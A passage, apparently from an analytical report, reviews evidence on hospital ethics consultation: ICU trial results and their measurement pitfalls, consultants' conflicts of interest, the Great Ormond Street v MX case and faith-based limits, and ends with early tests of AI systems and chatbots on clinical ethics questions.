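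Many patients didn't get the care the computer had assigned them. Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group (76%) had a consultation, and 77 of the 273 in the usual-care group (28%) also had one, because any member of the care team could still ask for it. Nanavaty thought this made it hard to tell whether consultation had caused the differences. But crossover usually makes a real effect look smaller, because the two groups end up with more similar care.

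Schneiderman had reported larger reductions in 2000 from a trial of 70 patients at one hospital, where those who died after being assigned to consultation had spent nine fewer days in intensive care. He also helped to run a later trial that failed to repeat these results. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) reports that trial, which tested whether an ethicist could do more good by getting involved before a conflict broke out. It enrolled 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days at a San Francisco hospital, and the ethicist joined the care of 174 of them, whether or not anyone had noticed an ethical problem.

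Among the patients who died, involving the ethicist early made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Both groups spent 11 days in intensive care. The ethicist's patients spent 23 days in the hospital and their treatment cost about $167,000, compared with 21 days and about $165,000 for the others. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, since the ethicist had a doctorate in bioethics, a clinical fellowship and three years of experience, according to *Do we understand the intervention?*. A better explanation, suggested by the Cochrane review, is that Schneiderman's consultants saw only patients with an identified conflict. Many of the San Francisco patients may not have had one.

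The fourth trial took place in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, randomly assigned 62 patients whose physician or nurse had asked for a consultation. Only six patients switched groups. Patients in the consultation group had shorter stays, and the researchers recorded a consensus about their goal of care far more often than in the other group.

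| Trial | Patients assigned to consultation / usual care | Died in the hospital | Days in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 35 / 35 | 60% / 60% | 9 fewer with consultation, among those who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 278 / 273 | 63% / 58% | 1.44 fewer with consultation, among those who died |
| Andereck and colleagues | 174 / 210 | 32% / 25% | No difference among those who died |
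| Chen and colleagues | 33 / 29 | 79% / 72% | 13 fewer with consultation, among all patients |

### Why counting only the patients who died can mislead

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial similar at the start. But a consultation can affect which patients die, so those who die in one group may differ from those who die in the other. Comparing only the patients who died therefore loses much of the advantage of randomizing.

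An invented example with four patients shows the problem. Under usual care, Ann and Beth die, and Carl and Dan go home. In a second scenario, a consultation leads the doctors to stop treating Dan, who would have recovered. In a third, the consultant learns that Beth would accept a risky operation her doctors thought she would refuse, and the operation saves her.

| | Usual care | Consultation ends Dan's treatment | Consultation saves Beth |
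|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Dies on day 6 | Dies on day 6 | Dies on day 6 |
| Beth | Dies on day 14 | Dies on day 14 | Goes home on day 14 |
| Carl | Goes home on day 20 | Goes home on day 20 | Goes home on day 20 |
| Dan | Goes home on day 12 | Dies on day 4 | Goes home on day 12 |
| Average stay of those who died | 10 days | 8 days | 6 days |
| Average stay of all four | 13 days | 11 days | 13 days |

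The average stay of patients who died falls by two days when the consultation results in Dan's death, and by four when it saves Beth's life. The consultation doesn't shorten a hopeless course of treatment in either case, but a researcher who saw only these averages might conclude that it did in both.

Extra deaths like Dan's probably can't explain the whole result of the 2003 trial. The consultation group had 17 more deaths. Suppose all 17 died as soon as they joined the trial, and the other 156 who died were just like the patients who died under usual care. Leaving out the 17 would raise the consultation group's average stay from 8.66 days to 9.6, which is still two days shorter than the usual-care average. But consultation could also have changed who died without changing the total, by saving some patients and ending treatment for others.

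Trials of other ways to help families make decisions in intensive care show the same pattern. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, a 2019 pooled analysis of such trials, found that the interventions shortened intensive care stays by 2.11 days among patients who died. Among all patients the reduction was only 0.79 days and could have been due to chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, pooled 15 trials with 3,678 patients and again found a shorter stay only among those who died. They considered that effect too small to matter much in practice. Only two of the 15 trials, the 2003 trial and the one in San Francisco, tested ethics consultation.

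We would expect this pattern if a service only shortened hopeless treatment, because it would have little effect on survivors and so a smaller average effect across all patients. But a service that only changed which patients died could produce the same numbers.

Counting everyone avoids this problem, but then a patient who dies early, like Dan, also has a short stay. Chen and colleagues counted everyone, and about three-quarters of their patients died. After the conflict arose, the median patient in the consultation group stayed in the hospital for 7 days, compared with 21 under usual care. The difference in total stay was much larger (25 days against 70), but most of it seems to have built up before anyone asked for a consultation, so consultation can't have caused that part. With 62 patients, random assignment can easily produce groups that differ from the start.

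*Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) pooled 16 studies, some of them without random assignment, and reported a larger benefit, an average of 4.65 fewer days in intensive care. In ordinary practice, staff choose which patients to refer, so without random assignment, differences between patients can easily look like effects of the service.

### Whether consultation leads to more deaths

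Schneiderman said the similar death rates in the 2003 trial should allay fears that consultation is a pretext for "pulling the plug", but the trial was too small to justify that much reassurance. It had fewer than 300 patients in each group, and a trial would need about 1,500 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 58% to 63%. The Cochrane review pooled all four trials and estimated that the risk of dying in the hospital was 10% higher with consultation, with a margin of error from 1% lower to 23% higher.

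A rise in hospital deaths wouldn't necessarily count against consultation either. If a consultant helps a family stop treatment that the patient had refused in advance, the patient dies sooner, as she wanted. Some of the additional patients who died in hospital might also have otherwise died elsewhere soon afterward. In one of the trials in the 2019 analysis, White and colleagues tested a broader support program. More patients in the supported group died in hospital, but the difference in deaths had disappeared by six months. An earlier death would still be a bad outcome for a patient who wanted to live, so the number of deaths means little without knowing what the patients wanted.

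### When fewer days of treatment are a benefit

In these trials, "nonbeneficial treatment" means life-sustaining treatment given to patients who died before leaving the hospital. Researchers can easily count it from medical records, but only in hindsight. Mrs. Hale's ten days on the ventilator would all count as nonbeneficial if she then died in the hospital, but not if she recovered enough to go to a nursing home, even though her doctors had equally good reasons for the treatment in both cases.

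The definition can also make a decision to stop treatment look right just because someone acted on it. If Tinslee Lewis had died after the Fort Worth committee's vote, her treatment up to then would have counted as nonbeneficial. Because the treatment continued and she went home, it doesn't count as nonbeneficial.

Fewer days of treatment are a benefit only if the patient didn't want the treatment or it couldn't help her. A dying man may want another week on a ventilator so that his daughter can fly home. The Cochrane review also says that some of the treatment before death was probably what patients wanted. Nanavaty recalls a mother who asked about her dying daughter, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?" The definition also ignores unwanted treatment of survivors. A patient who had refused long-term ventilation but left the hospital on a ventilator would add nothing to the total.

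It also matters whose treatment becomes shorter. *Ethics committee consultation due to conflict over life-sustaining treatment* reports that patients in these consultations had 2.5 times the odds of being nonwhite and 1.8 times the odds of having a low income, compared with other inpatients. This doesn't mean consultants treated them unfairly, but if consultation shortens treatment that patients want, nonwhite and low-income patients will lose more of it.

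A newer study from Taiwan has the same gap. Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital has required an ethics consultation whenever a patient, relative or clinician asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,150 patients who had these consultations from 2013 to 2020. Among those with neurological conditions, the average hospital stay fell from 30 days in the first two years to 23 in the last three, and the time from consultation to withdrawal of treatment fell from 5 days to 2.6.

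Every patient had a consultation, so Lin and colleagues had no group to compare them with. Taiwan had also changed its law on withdrawing treatment in 2013, and stays could have shortened as doctors got used to the new rules. Since these patients were all having life support withdrawn, a shorter stay often meant an earlier death. About a quarter of the neurological patients didn't die in the hospital even after treatment stopped, so their earlier treatment wouldn't have counted under the American trials' definition.

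### Satisfaction and agreement

Satisfaction is the easiest of the four aims to measure, and the results are good. In the studies that Au and colleagues pooled, 383 of 435 people found the consultation helpful. In the 2003 trial, 87% of the patients and relatives who answered found it helpful, as did 92% of the staff. About three in ten of the patients and relatives also found it stressful. About eight in ten staff agreed with the decision reached, compared with about seven in ten among families.

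These ratings come only from people who had a consultation, so they can't show whether it made anyone happier with the patient's care. In the San Francisco trial, people in both the ethicist's group and the usual-care group rated care in general. Among patients and relatives, 74.8% of the ethicist's group rated it highly, compared with 83.6% of the usual-care group. Among physicians and nurses, the figures were 86.1% and 81.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Cochrane review nevertheless raises the possibility that a service provided by the hospital satisfies staff more than it satisfies families.

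Ratings are also a poor guide to quality. Chen and colleagues point out that a physician may be pleased because the consultant agreed with her, and a family may be unhappy with an excellent consultation because they didn't get what they wanted.

Much of the newer research still asks staff what they think. Masilla, Corsano and colleagues (2026), in *The VALUE Study*, interviewed 28 staff who had used or taken part in the ethics service at the Gemelli hospital in Rome. They valued the consultant for mediating between professions and making them feel less alone with hard decisions. In 68% of the interviews, staff talked about help in judging whether treatment was proportionate to its likely benefit. The interviewers had raised many of these topics themselves, so the study's percentages partly reflect the questions. *How to implement a clinical ethics committee in an oncological research hospital*,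 another Italian study, reports that participants considered their new committee a success, but many of the participants were committee members.

No patients or relatives took part in the Gemelli interviews. One staff member had wanted help getting a family to understand a patient's condition and accept that they might soon have to choose between intensifying treatment and withdrawing it. That could be kind and necessary, but the family might have described the conversation as pressure.

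The main evidence on resolving conflict comes from Chen and colleagues. They recorded a consensus for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group and 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group. But they defined consensus differently for each group. Under usual care, the patient or family had to agree with the care team. In the consultation group, somebody only had to follow one of the acceptable options the consultant had suggested.

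Mrs. Hale's consultant considered both withdrawing and continuing the ventilator acceptable under certain conditions. If the ventilator stayed on while her children were still fighting about it, the case would fail the first test but could pass the second. The researchers also asked only staff whether there was consensus. Au and colleagues estimate that consultation multiplies the odds of consensus by about four, but their margin of error runs from almost no effect to a sixteenfold increase.

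### Whether the decisions are better

The Cochrane review looked for evidence on decisional conflict (how torn people feel about a choice), moral distress, patients' involvement in decisions and their quality of life. None of the four trials it included measured any of these directly. The trials used 41 outcome measures in total, but the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low even for satisfaction and consensus. It therefore reaches no conclusion about whether consultation works.

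Bell and colleagues looked beyond randomized trials and found a similar gap. Of their 48 studies, 31 measured some aspect of quality, often satisfaction, and 19 measured clinical results. Few used validated questionnaires, meaning ones tested to check that they measure what they should. The Euro-MCD, for staff discussions, is one exception. Bell and colleagues want researchers to agree on a core set of outcomes so that they can at least compare studies.

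There is hardly any evidence on whether ethics consultation improves the quality of the decision itself. Ellen Fox and colleagues proposed "ethicality" as an outcome, but as of 2014 Chen and colleagues knew of no study that had reported a way to measure it. The VA's tool scores the consultant's written reasoning, and a well-reasoned note can still precede a bad decision. Wang and colleagues pooled ratings of decision quality and found no improvement, but none of the trials that collected those ratings had tested ethics consultation.

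Fox has argued that services can demonstrate some of their value without rigorous outcome studies. In *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent*, she suggests that they identify best practices they aren't meeting and track their improvement. This is sensible for a small hospital, which could never run its own trial. But a service could follow every standard without changing the treatment patients receive.

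### A trial that would settle more

A better trial could randomize hospitals instead of patients. ASBH's standards let anyone involved in a case request a consultation, so a hospital with an active service can't fairly refuse one to half its patients. But many hospitals hardly use their service. Researchers could give 40 of them trained consultants over two years, in random order, and compare the hospitals that had them with those still waiting. Every hospital would eventually get consultants, and fewer patients would cross over between groups.

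Independent nurses would look for conflicts over treatment in every hospital, using the same criteria. If the hospitals' own staff did this, staff at hospitals with a new ethics service might notice more conflicts, or milder ones, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

Before any consultation began, a researcher would write down what was known about the patient's wishes. Written directives wouldn't be enough, because in Kaohsiung only 50 of the 1,150 patients had one, though about 250 had expressed some wish about the end of life. The researcher would interview the patient if possible, and otherwise each close relative separately. Reviewers who didn't know which patients had a consultation would later judge whether the treatment matched those wishes. Studies of conversations about end-of-life care have already compared treatment with patients' documented wishes, so this comparison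 is feasible.

The researchers would count every patient, including survivors, and follow them for six months. They would ask relatives and staff in both groups the same questions about whether they agreed with the decision, and use validated scales to measure how torn or distressed they felt. If treatment matched the patient's wishes in 60% of cases without consultation, the researchers would need about 350 patients in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise to 70%. A trial that randomized hospitals instead of patients would need more, because patients in the same hospital tend to get similar care.

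Such a trial could also test one of the disagreements about the consultant's role. Consultants in some hospitals would only facilitate, while those in others would also say which option they thought best. If families who heard an opinion felt less torn and still chose what the patient would have wanted, that would be good evidence for directive counsel. If they went against the patient's wishes more often than other families, that would be evidence that advice can lead families away from those wishes.

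The trial would be least informative about patients like Mrs. Hale, whose wishes nobody knows. For them, reviewers could check whether the right people made the decision, understood the prognosis and considered all the acceptable options. But two families could meet all these conditions and make opposite choices about the windpipe operation, and six months of follow-up wouldn't show which family had chosen well.

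## Whether a hospital's own ethics service can be independent and legitimate

When nobody can show which choice was right, families have to judge advice partly by where it comes from. The hospital pays Mrs. Hale's consultant, and its intensive care unit is short of beds. If the consultant advised the children to stop the ventilator, they might wonder whether the hospital just wanted the bed.

Meyers (2007), in *Clinical Ethics Consulting and Conflict of Interest Structurally Intertwined*, calls the consultant's conflict of interest unavoidable. The hospital pays the consultants, appoints the committee, and has a stake in many of their cases. A long stay loses money if the insurer pays a fixed sum per patient, but can be profitable if it pays by the day. Fear of a lawsuit is usually a reason to continue treatment. Because these interests don't all favor the same advice, a family can't easily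 tell which way a consultant might be biased.

An ethics service can be independent without being legitimate, and vice versa. It is independent if its consultants can say what they think without risking their jobs or their standing. It is legitimate if the people affected have good reason to accept its part in the decision, even when they dislike the advice.

### What consultants and staff report

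Frolic and Chidwick (2010), in *A Pilot Qualitative Study of "Conflicts of Interests and/or Conflicting Interests"*, interviewed 13 Canadian ethicists about their conflicts of interest. To protect them, the researchers merged their stories into five composite cases, on themes such as research funding that conflicted with research ethics and competing loyalties within the hospital. The ethicists worried more about their job security, reputation and relationships with colleagues than about financial gain or favors for relatives, and none of the stories involved the usual kinds of either. According to Heesters (2019), in *How Legal Theory Could Save the Life of Health Care Ethics*, over half of the ethicists had changed employers or left the field because of these experiences.

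Only 13 people agreed to share their stories, even with a promise of confidentiality, and Heesters notes that they may have been the most or the least conflicted in the field. The interviewers also left "conflict of interest" undefined, so some of the stories are about unclear job descriptions instead. The study shows that pressure can drive ethicists out of their jobs, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

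Part of the problem is that an ethicist under pressure often has very few colleagues in the hospital who do the same work, whereas a nurse can turn to other nurses. Loyalty to the hospital can also affect an ethicist's judgment, even without any threat. Heesters discusses an ethicist named Rowell who was involved in a dispute over a drug trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. She may have feared losing her job or a raise, but she evidently felt loyal to the hospital too.

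People who call the ethics service can also face pressure. *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2008) reports a survey of 1,215 nurses and social workers in four US states, about half of whom had access to a service. Among those with access, 3% had experienced retaliation for seeking a consultation and 9% had seen it happen to a colleague. Another 30% had no experience of it but considered it a realistic fear. Those who feared retaliation were not significantly less likely to request a consultation, but the margin of error was wide enough that fear could have cut the odds of a request by more than three-quarters or nearly doubled them.

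There is less evidence about how executives treat consultants. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021), a report from the second national survey, found that 80.5% of hospitals had an ethics representative in the executive leadership. An ally at that level might help a consultant when a powerful surgeon complains about her. But executives are also responsible for the hospital's budget, and the figure doesn't show whether they protect consultants or pressure them.

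### The code of ethics and other safeguards

Tarzian and Wocial's *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2015) reproduces ASBH's 2014 code with a commentary. The code distinguishes conflicts of interest, such as an employee's reluctance to disagree with someone influential, from conflicts of obligation, in which a consultant has competing duties. For example, a consultant who also directs an intensive care unit may feel pressure to shorten patients' stays.

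The code's three main strategies for both kinds of conflict are avoidance, recusal and disclosure. A service with several consultants can assign cases so that nobody advises on a close colleague's patient. A consultant with a conflict can hand the case to someone else or tell the family about the conflict. Some consultants tell every family at the start that the hospital pays them.

As a matter of integrity, consultants should be open about who funds them and whom they report to, and should refuse to give a "stamp of approval" to practices they believe violate agreed ethical standards. Tarzian and Wocial add that nobody should take a consulting job at a hospital that forbids routinely including patients or their surrogates.

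Tarzian and Wocial apply these rules to a patient on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The machine isn't achieving its purpose, but the surrogate wants to continue. The hospital receives a fixed payment for the patient, so it would save money by stopping. Tarzian and Wocial see more reason to suspect bias if the consultant recommends stopping without involving the relevant people or adequately justifying the advice. A fair process makes crude bias easier to detect, but it gives less protection when several options are acceptable, because a consultant who wants to please her employer can usually find respectable reasons for the cheaper one.

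They also say that being paid by the hospital doesn't in itself create a conflict of interest, which is hard to reconcile with the code's own example of the reluctant employee. Disclosing the payment doesn't remove the conflict. If Mrs. Hale's daughter learns that the hospital pays the consultant, she still has no other consultant to call. She may even trust this one more for being frank, as some participants in medical research seem to do when investigators disclose a conflict.

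A family also can't enforce the code. Tarzian and Wocial call its obligations aspirational and explain that the drafters wrote "should" rather than "must" because consultants had no required exam, clinical internship, accredited degree or license. The HEC-C exam hasn't changed this, since few consultants hold the credential.

Some safeguards against conflicts of interest bring in other people. *Conflicts of interest in clinical ethics consults* (2020) lists six possible responses: doing nothing, disclosing the conflict, getting a second opinion, referring the case to another consultant, referring it to the hospital's committee, and seeking an outside consultant. Only the last clearly moves the case outside the hospital. In rural areas, where no other consultant may be available, Tarzian and Wocial suggest that the consultant do the consultation anyway and ask colleagues elsewhere to review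 it. But those colleagues would depend on the consultant's account, and their criticism might arrive after the patient had died.

Many committees include community members, who don't depend on the hospital for their living and can influence how the committee works. At Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, lay members pressed the ethics committee to let parents attend its meetings. But the hospital generally chooses these members, and its staff usually outnumber them. In Fort Worth, the three people on the committee who didn't work for the hospital voted with the 19 who did.

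Another safeguard is to separate the ethics service from risk management, the office that protects the hospital against claims. However, hospitals often combine ethics with other kinds of oversight. Danis and colleagues found that the ethics program covered regulatory compliance in 29% of hospitals and business ethics in 26%. A broad program may be better able to fix a policy that keeps causing disputes. But a nurse may hesitate to confide in an office that also checks whether she followed the rules.

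Hardly any research tests whether these safeguards change the advice families get. Researchers could start by giving consultants the same written case but telling only half of them that the hospital was losing money on the patient. If the two halves gave different advice, researchers could repeat the experiment with consultants from outside the hospital.

### Why an outsider might not do better

Heesters doubts that outside ethicists would be more independent, and compares them with the private boards that review drug trials for a fee. Critics fear that companies shop around for a lenient board, so a strict one may lose business. A firm that sold ethics consultations to hospitals would have a similar reason not to annoy its clients. Heesters served on the committee that wrote the ASBH code and so isn't a neutral judge of in-house ethicists, but the comparison is a good one, because an outside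 consultant is little more independent if the hospital still chooses and pays her.

Being close to the wards also helps consultants do their work. An insider may know that a certain physician calls every severe stroke hopeless, or that the night nurses see relatives the day team never meets. ASBH encourages consultants to join morning rounds so that staff know who they are and how to reach them. A consultant can't help until staff call. Danis and colleagues found that hospitals with fewer than 100 beds most often named underuse as their ethics program's greatest challenge. Staff at these hospitals would probably be even slower to call a stranger.

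Mrs. Hale's physician wanted to keep outsiders away, but the consultation happened because a night nurse knew about the service and called it. An outside body might have received only the physician's summary, which referred to "meaningful recovery".

This argument strongly supports using insiders for ordinary cases, where the staff disagree among themselves or a family needs help. It is weaker when the family's dispute is with the hospital. A nurse may be willing to call the consultant because they know each other, but that familiarity may make a patient's daughter suspicious of the consultant. In those disputes, the family should at least be able to ask for an outside consultant or, where one exists, a committee drawn from several hospitals.

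### Great Ormond Street v MX

Suppose a panel with no ties to the hospital read Mrs. Hale's record and issued advice without speaking to her children. The panel would be independent, but her children could fairly object that it had advised on their mother's death without hearing from anyone who knew her.

Parents in London had a similar complaint in 2020. Their nine-year-old daughter, known in court as X, had a severe brain injury, damaged lungs and a failing transplanted kidney. She was blind, couldn't speak, and had spent about 16 days at home in seven years. On May 15, the ethics committee at Great Ormond Street discussed her case without her parents. It agreed that further invasive treatment was not in her best interests and that her care should focus on comfort. Two weeks later the hospital applied to the High Court for permission to limit her treatment.

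In *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children NHS Foundation Trust v MX*, the judge (Russell, 2020) criticized how the ethics committee had worked. She accepted that professionals sometimes need to talk frankly among themselves, but described the lack of involvement by patients or families as "itself an issue of medical ethics" and was surprised that no guidance required their involvement. She wrote that a family could submit its views in a note or letter even when a meeting was arranged hastily. Staff had told the parents the outcome later that day, but in her view this didn't repair the process, and it added to their anxiety and sense of exclusion.

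Russell did not find that the committee had reached the wrong conclusion. After two mediation meetings and evidence from independent experts, the parents stopped opposing limits on invasive ventilation and dialysis. The judge had to decide only about a gentler form of breathing support and a possible return to intensive care. She allowed the breathing support in some circumstances and refused to rule out a return to intensive care.

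The committee had nevertheless missed evidence relevant to weighing the burdens of treatment against X's enjoyment of life. X's father told the court that she chose between lip balms by smell and smiled at the one she wanted. She liked to startle nurses by swiping at their badges, and laughed harder if they pretended to scold her. Russell held that the best evidence about X's quality of life came from her parents.

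### How British committees responded

The hospital apologized in a statement printed by The BMJ (2020) and said the family should have been invited. It explained that the committee had met urgently because X's condition was changing quickly. Sokol (2020), in *A wake-up call for clinical ethics committees*, argued that committees now had to examine the quality and fairness of their work. He also wondered whether some would collapse under the new expectations and whether clinicians would refer fewer cases. Wheeler (2020), in *Parents participating in clinical ethics committees*, told staff at a hospital in Southampton that the judgment raised the question of what role such a committee plays.

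The answer affects how much of a voice families are owed. British committees advise clinicians, who remain responsible for the decision, so one could argue that only the clinicians need to hear from parents. But the clinicians may be in dispute with the parents. Wilkinson and Dunn note in *Must Clinical Ethics Committees Involve Patients or Families in their Meetings?* that relations between X's parents and the clinical team had broken down. If a committee hears only from the team in such a dispute, it learns the parents' case from the people they disagree with.

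Brierley, Archard and Cave, in *Involving parents in paediatric clinical ethics committee deliberations*, defend inviting parents. Two of the three sit on the Great Ormond Street committee, which they say invites parents routinely, despite what happened with X. The first parent attended in 2008 and treated the meeting like a court hearing, giving evidence to a room full of strangers. The committee has since changed the procedure:

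1. The chair meets the parents beforehand, explains the process and listens to their views.
2. The parents attend the middle third of the meeting, with a friend or faith leader if they like. Only a few committee members and the key clinicians stay for this part.
3. The chair and the lead clinician tell the parents the conclusions within hours, and a summary goes into the child's record within days.

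Brierley and colleagues give three reasons for listening to parents. Parents know what their child enjoys and will tolerate, they can describe what the family adds to the child's life, and they may carry most of the burden of further care. But Brierley and colleagues deny that the choice belongs to parents or that parents know better than everyone else what is best overall.

They report that parents overwhelmingly support the process, although they give no numbers and the hospital collected the feedback itself. The exceptions were parents who already had serious difficulties with the hospital's teams and parents who hadn't attended. Some of those who didn't attend had been unavailable, but until recently the referring team could also veto parents' attendance. This let one side of a dispute exclude the other, and teams were probably most tempted to do so when parents most needed to be heard.

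Other British committees have been slow to follow. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey in which Great Ormond Street's was the only committee in the country that regularly invited patients or relatives. In 2022 a second judge, Mrs Justice Arbuthnot, considered a similar complaint in the case of William Verden, a 17-year-old whose doctors disagreed with his family about a kidney transplant. She suggested that committees hear from the parents in one part of a meeting and the clinicians in another. At a workshop in June 2025, the UK Clinical Ethics Network was still discussing who should sit on a committee (UKCEN, 2025).

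### Faith-based hospitals

A family can have a full hearing and still face limits it had no part in setting. Consultants in faith-based hospitals, for example, have to follow religious doctrine. The US Catholic bishops' directives prohibit direct sterilization. They also treat tube feeding as obligatory in principle for patients who could live indefinitely with it, including those who are permanently unconscious, unless it becomes excessively burdensome.

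Suppose that Mrs. Hale came off the ventilator but couldn't swallow. A consultant at a secular hospital might tell her children that they could decline a feeding tube if they believed she would have refused it. A consultant at a Catholic hospital might not mention that option. If an ambulance had brought Mrs. Hale there, her children might not know that Catholic teaching had shaped the advice, and might assume that every ethicist would say the same.

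Even if the consultant were entirely free of pressure and sincerely shared the hospital's faith, her independence would not explain why the bishops' teaching should limit the choices of a family that doesn't accept it. Religious hospitals can answer that their mission is public, that Catholic patients may want advice that fits their faith, and that secular hospitals also work from moral assumptions. Danis and colleagues quote one Catholic model for ethics programs, which aims partly to support the "identity and integrity of an organization". This is a legitimate aim for a religious institution, but patients who expect an adviser committed only to them should know about it.

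The ASBH code treats a consultant's beliefs differently from a hospital's. A consultant with a strong moral objection to assisted reproduction should withdraw from cases that involve it, and shouldn't take a job where they are routine. But if the hospital has the same objection, its consultants are supposed to work within it. One defense of this difference is that patients can look up a hospital's doctrine but can't predict the beliefs of whoever is on call. That defense depends on patients knowing the doctrine. The code's list of things consultants should be open about doesn't mention the hospital's doctrine, although "the boundaries of their responsibilities" could be read to include it.

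A consultant could address this concern by telling the family at the first meeting that the hospital follows Catholic teaching, and naming the options another hospital might offer. The family could then ask for a transfer. If the town had only one hospital or the patient was too sick to move, the family would at least know that the limits on their options came from the hospital's religion and not from a consensus among ethicists.

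## How AI systems perform when asked for clinical ethics advice

Mrs. Hale's children could also describe her case to a chatbot, which is independent of the hospital. The night nurse could do the same if she didn't want to wait for a consultant to call back. An AI moral advisor is any AI system that people consult about what someone ought to do, whether or not it was built for that purpose.

Evidence on how AI systems handle clinical ethics is recent. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a 2023 systematic review, analyzed 44 publications, only one of which was based on empirical research. Since then, researchers have given written cases to many general chatbots. These run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write replies. Companies often replace their models and have already released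 stronger ones than any in these tests. Meier (2026) points out in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that one model's shortcomings need not recur in its successors.

### Systems built for hospitals

MedEthEx, a program from 2006, handled only dilemmas in which a patient with capacity refuses beneficial treatment. An ethicist trained it by scoring how strongly each of four moral duties applied to a case and saying which response was right. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would advise.

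A team in Munich built a more ambitious system, METHAD, which Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, presented as a proof of concept. It covers many kinds of cases and works in four steps:

1. The user answers up to 20 questions, such as how much longer the patient would probably live with the treatment, how likely side effects are, and whether the patient has capacity.
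2. Each answer raises or lowers a value for beneficence, nonmaleficence or autonomy. Some answers count more than others.
3. These values influence one another over several rounds until the numbers settle.
4. METHAD gives a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor).

Meier and colleagues left out justice, the fourth principle, because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources fairly. The user has to decide separately whether a treatment costs too much.

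The team trained METHAD on cases from published collections, each labeled with the recommended decision. If the source didn't recommend one, the team's ethicists decided what an ethics committee would most likely have said. The training program started with random weights, kept those that came closest to the labels, and combined and varied them over many rounds. There were only 69 cases, so the team repeatedly trained METHAD on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen ones. A result counted as agreement if it was on the same side of 0.5 as the label, so 0.55 agreed with a label of 1.

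METHAD performed worst when patients with capacity refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood. Its scores in favor of treating them were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, patients had wanted the treatments that helped them, so METHAD had few examples showing that a refusal can outweigh a large benefit. The team added more cases of refusal to correct the problem. But whether to respect such refusals is one of the few questions in clinical ethics with a clear legal answer, and a single agreement rate doesn't show that many of the errors are of this kind.

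The form would also be hard to fill in for Mrs. Hale. It includes a question about how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes, but her children disagree about what she wanted. Someone would have to decide whom to believe before METHAD could calculate anything.

In *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, Dutta Roy (2025) proposes a system that would take more account of the people involved. It would use AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks in several steps and use other programs. BAIA would gather the family's story and the facts under each topic of the four-box method, and look for a similar past case. It would then draw a "mattering map" of what matters most to the patient and family, weigh the four principles, and work out what might happen under each option. It could also consult METHAD.

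Dutta Roy describes how BAIA would handle two published cases, one about a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure whose family wanted everything done, and one about conjoined twins. The ethics team, not the software, would interview the family. The article reports no test of BAIA's performance, so Dutta Roy's claim that it would reduce moral distress is a hypothesis.

In their August 2026 *American Journal of Bioethics* editorial, *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, Stroud and Sharp expect AI to take on parts of the consultant's job. Agents could summarize a patient's record, find the relevant laws and hospital policies, or draft the note after a family meeting. They could also talk with patients and relatives to clarify their values. Later systems might give a consultant a second opinion or help clinicians in places with no ethics service.

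These uses carry different risks. A consultant can check a summary against the record, but a clinician with no ethics training and nobody to ask may not notice bad moral advice. Drafting a note also takes judgment, and Stroud and Sharp wonder whether a documentation tool would capture subtle points of agreement and disagreement. A tool might write that Mrs. Hale's family "agreed to continue treatment" and leave out that her children had agreed to only ten more days, for different reasons.

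### Questions with an agreed answer

Some tests use questions that have a correct answer, or at least one that a panel accepts. *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, January 2026) reports on three chatbots that took a test Sokol uses to teach clinicians accused of overstepping professional boundaries. The chatbots had to pick the best and worst responses to each of 11 scenarios. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (Desai, Gorsky and Zelenski, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions written for medical students and trainee orthopedic surgeons.

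Other researchers compared chatbots with physicians or regulations. Mugu, Carr and colleagues wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and used the majority view of five physicians as the standard (*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, 2025). Xu, Ji and colleagues tested eight models on China's rules for assisted reproduction, mostly with open-ended questions (*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, 2026).

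| Test | Model versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sokol | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 | 22, 22 and 21 points out of 22 |
| Desai and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 140 and 180 correct out of 200, compared with about 142 for the average human test taker |
| Mugu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 1.5 | Matched the physicians on 27, 26 and 22 of 44 cases, and on 39, 40 and 38 after the researchers improved the prompts |
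| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (671B), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1 (7B), and four others | Unsafe or misleading answers to 3.75%, 4.75%, 16% and 29.91% of 906 open questions for the four named models |

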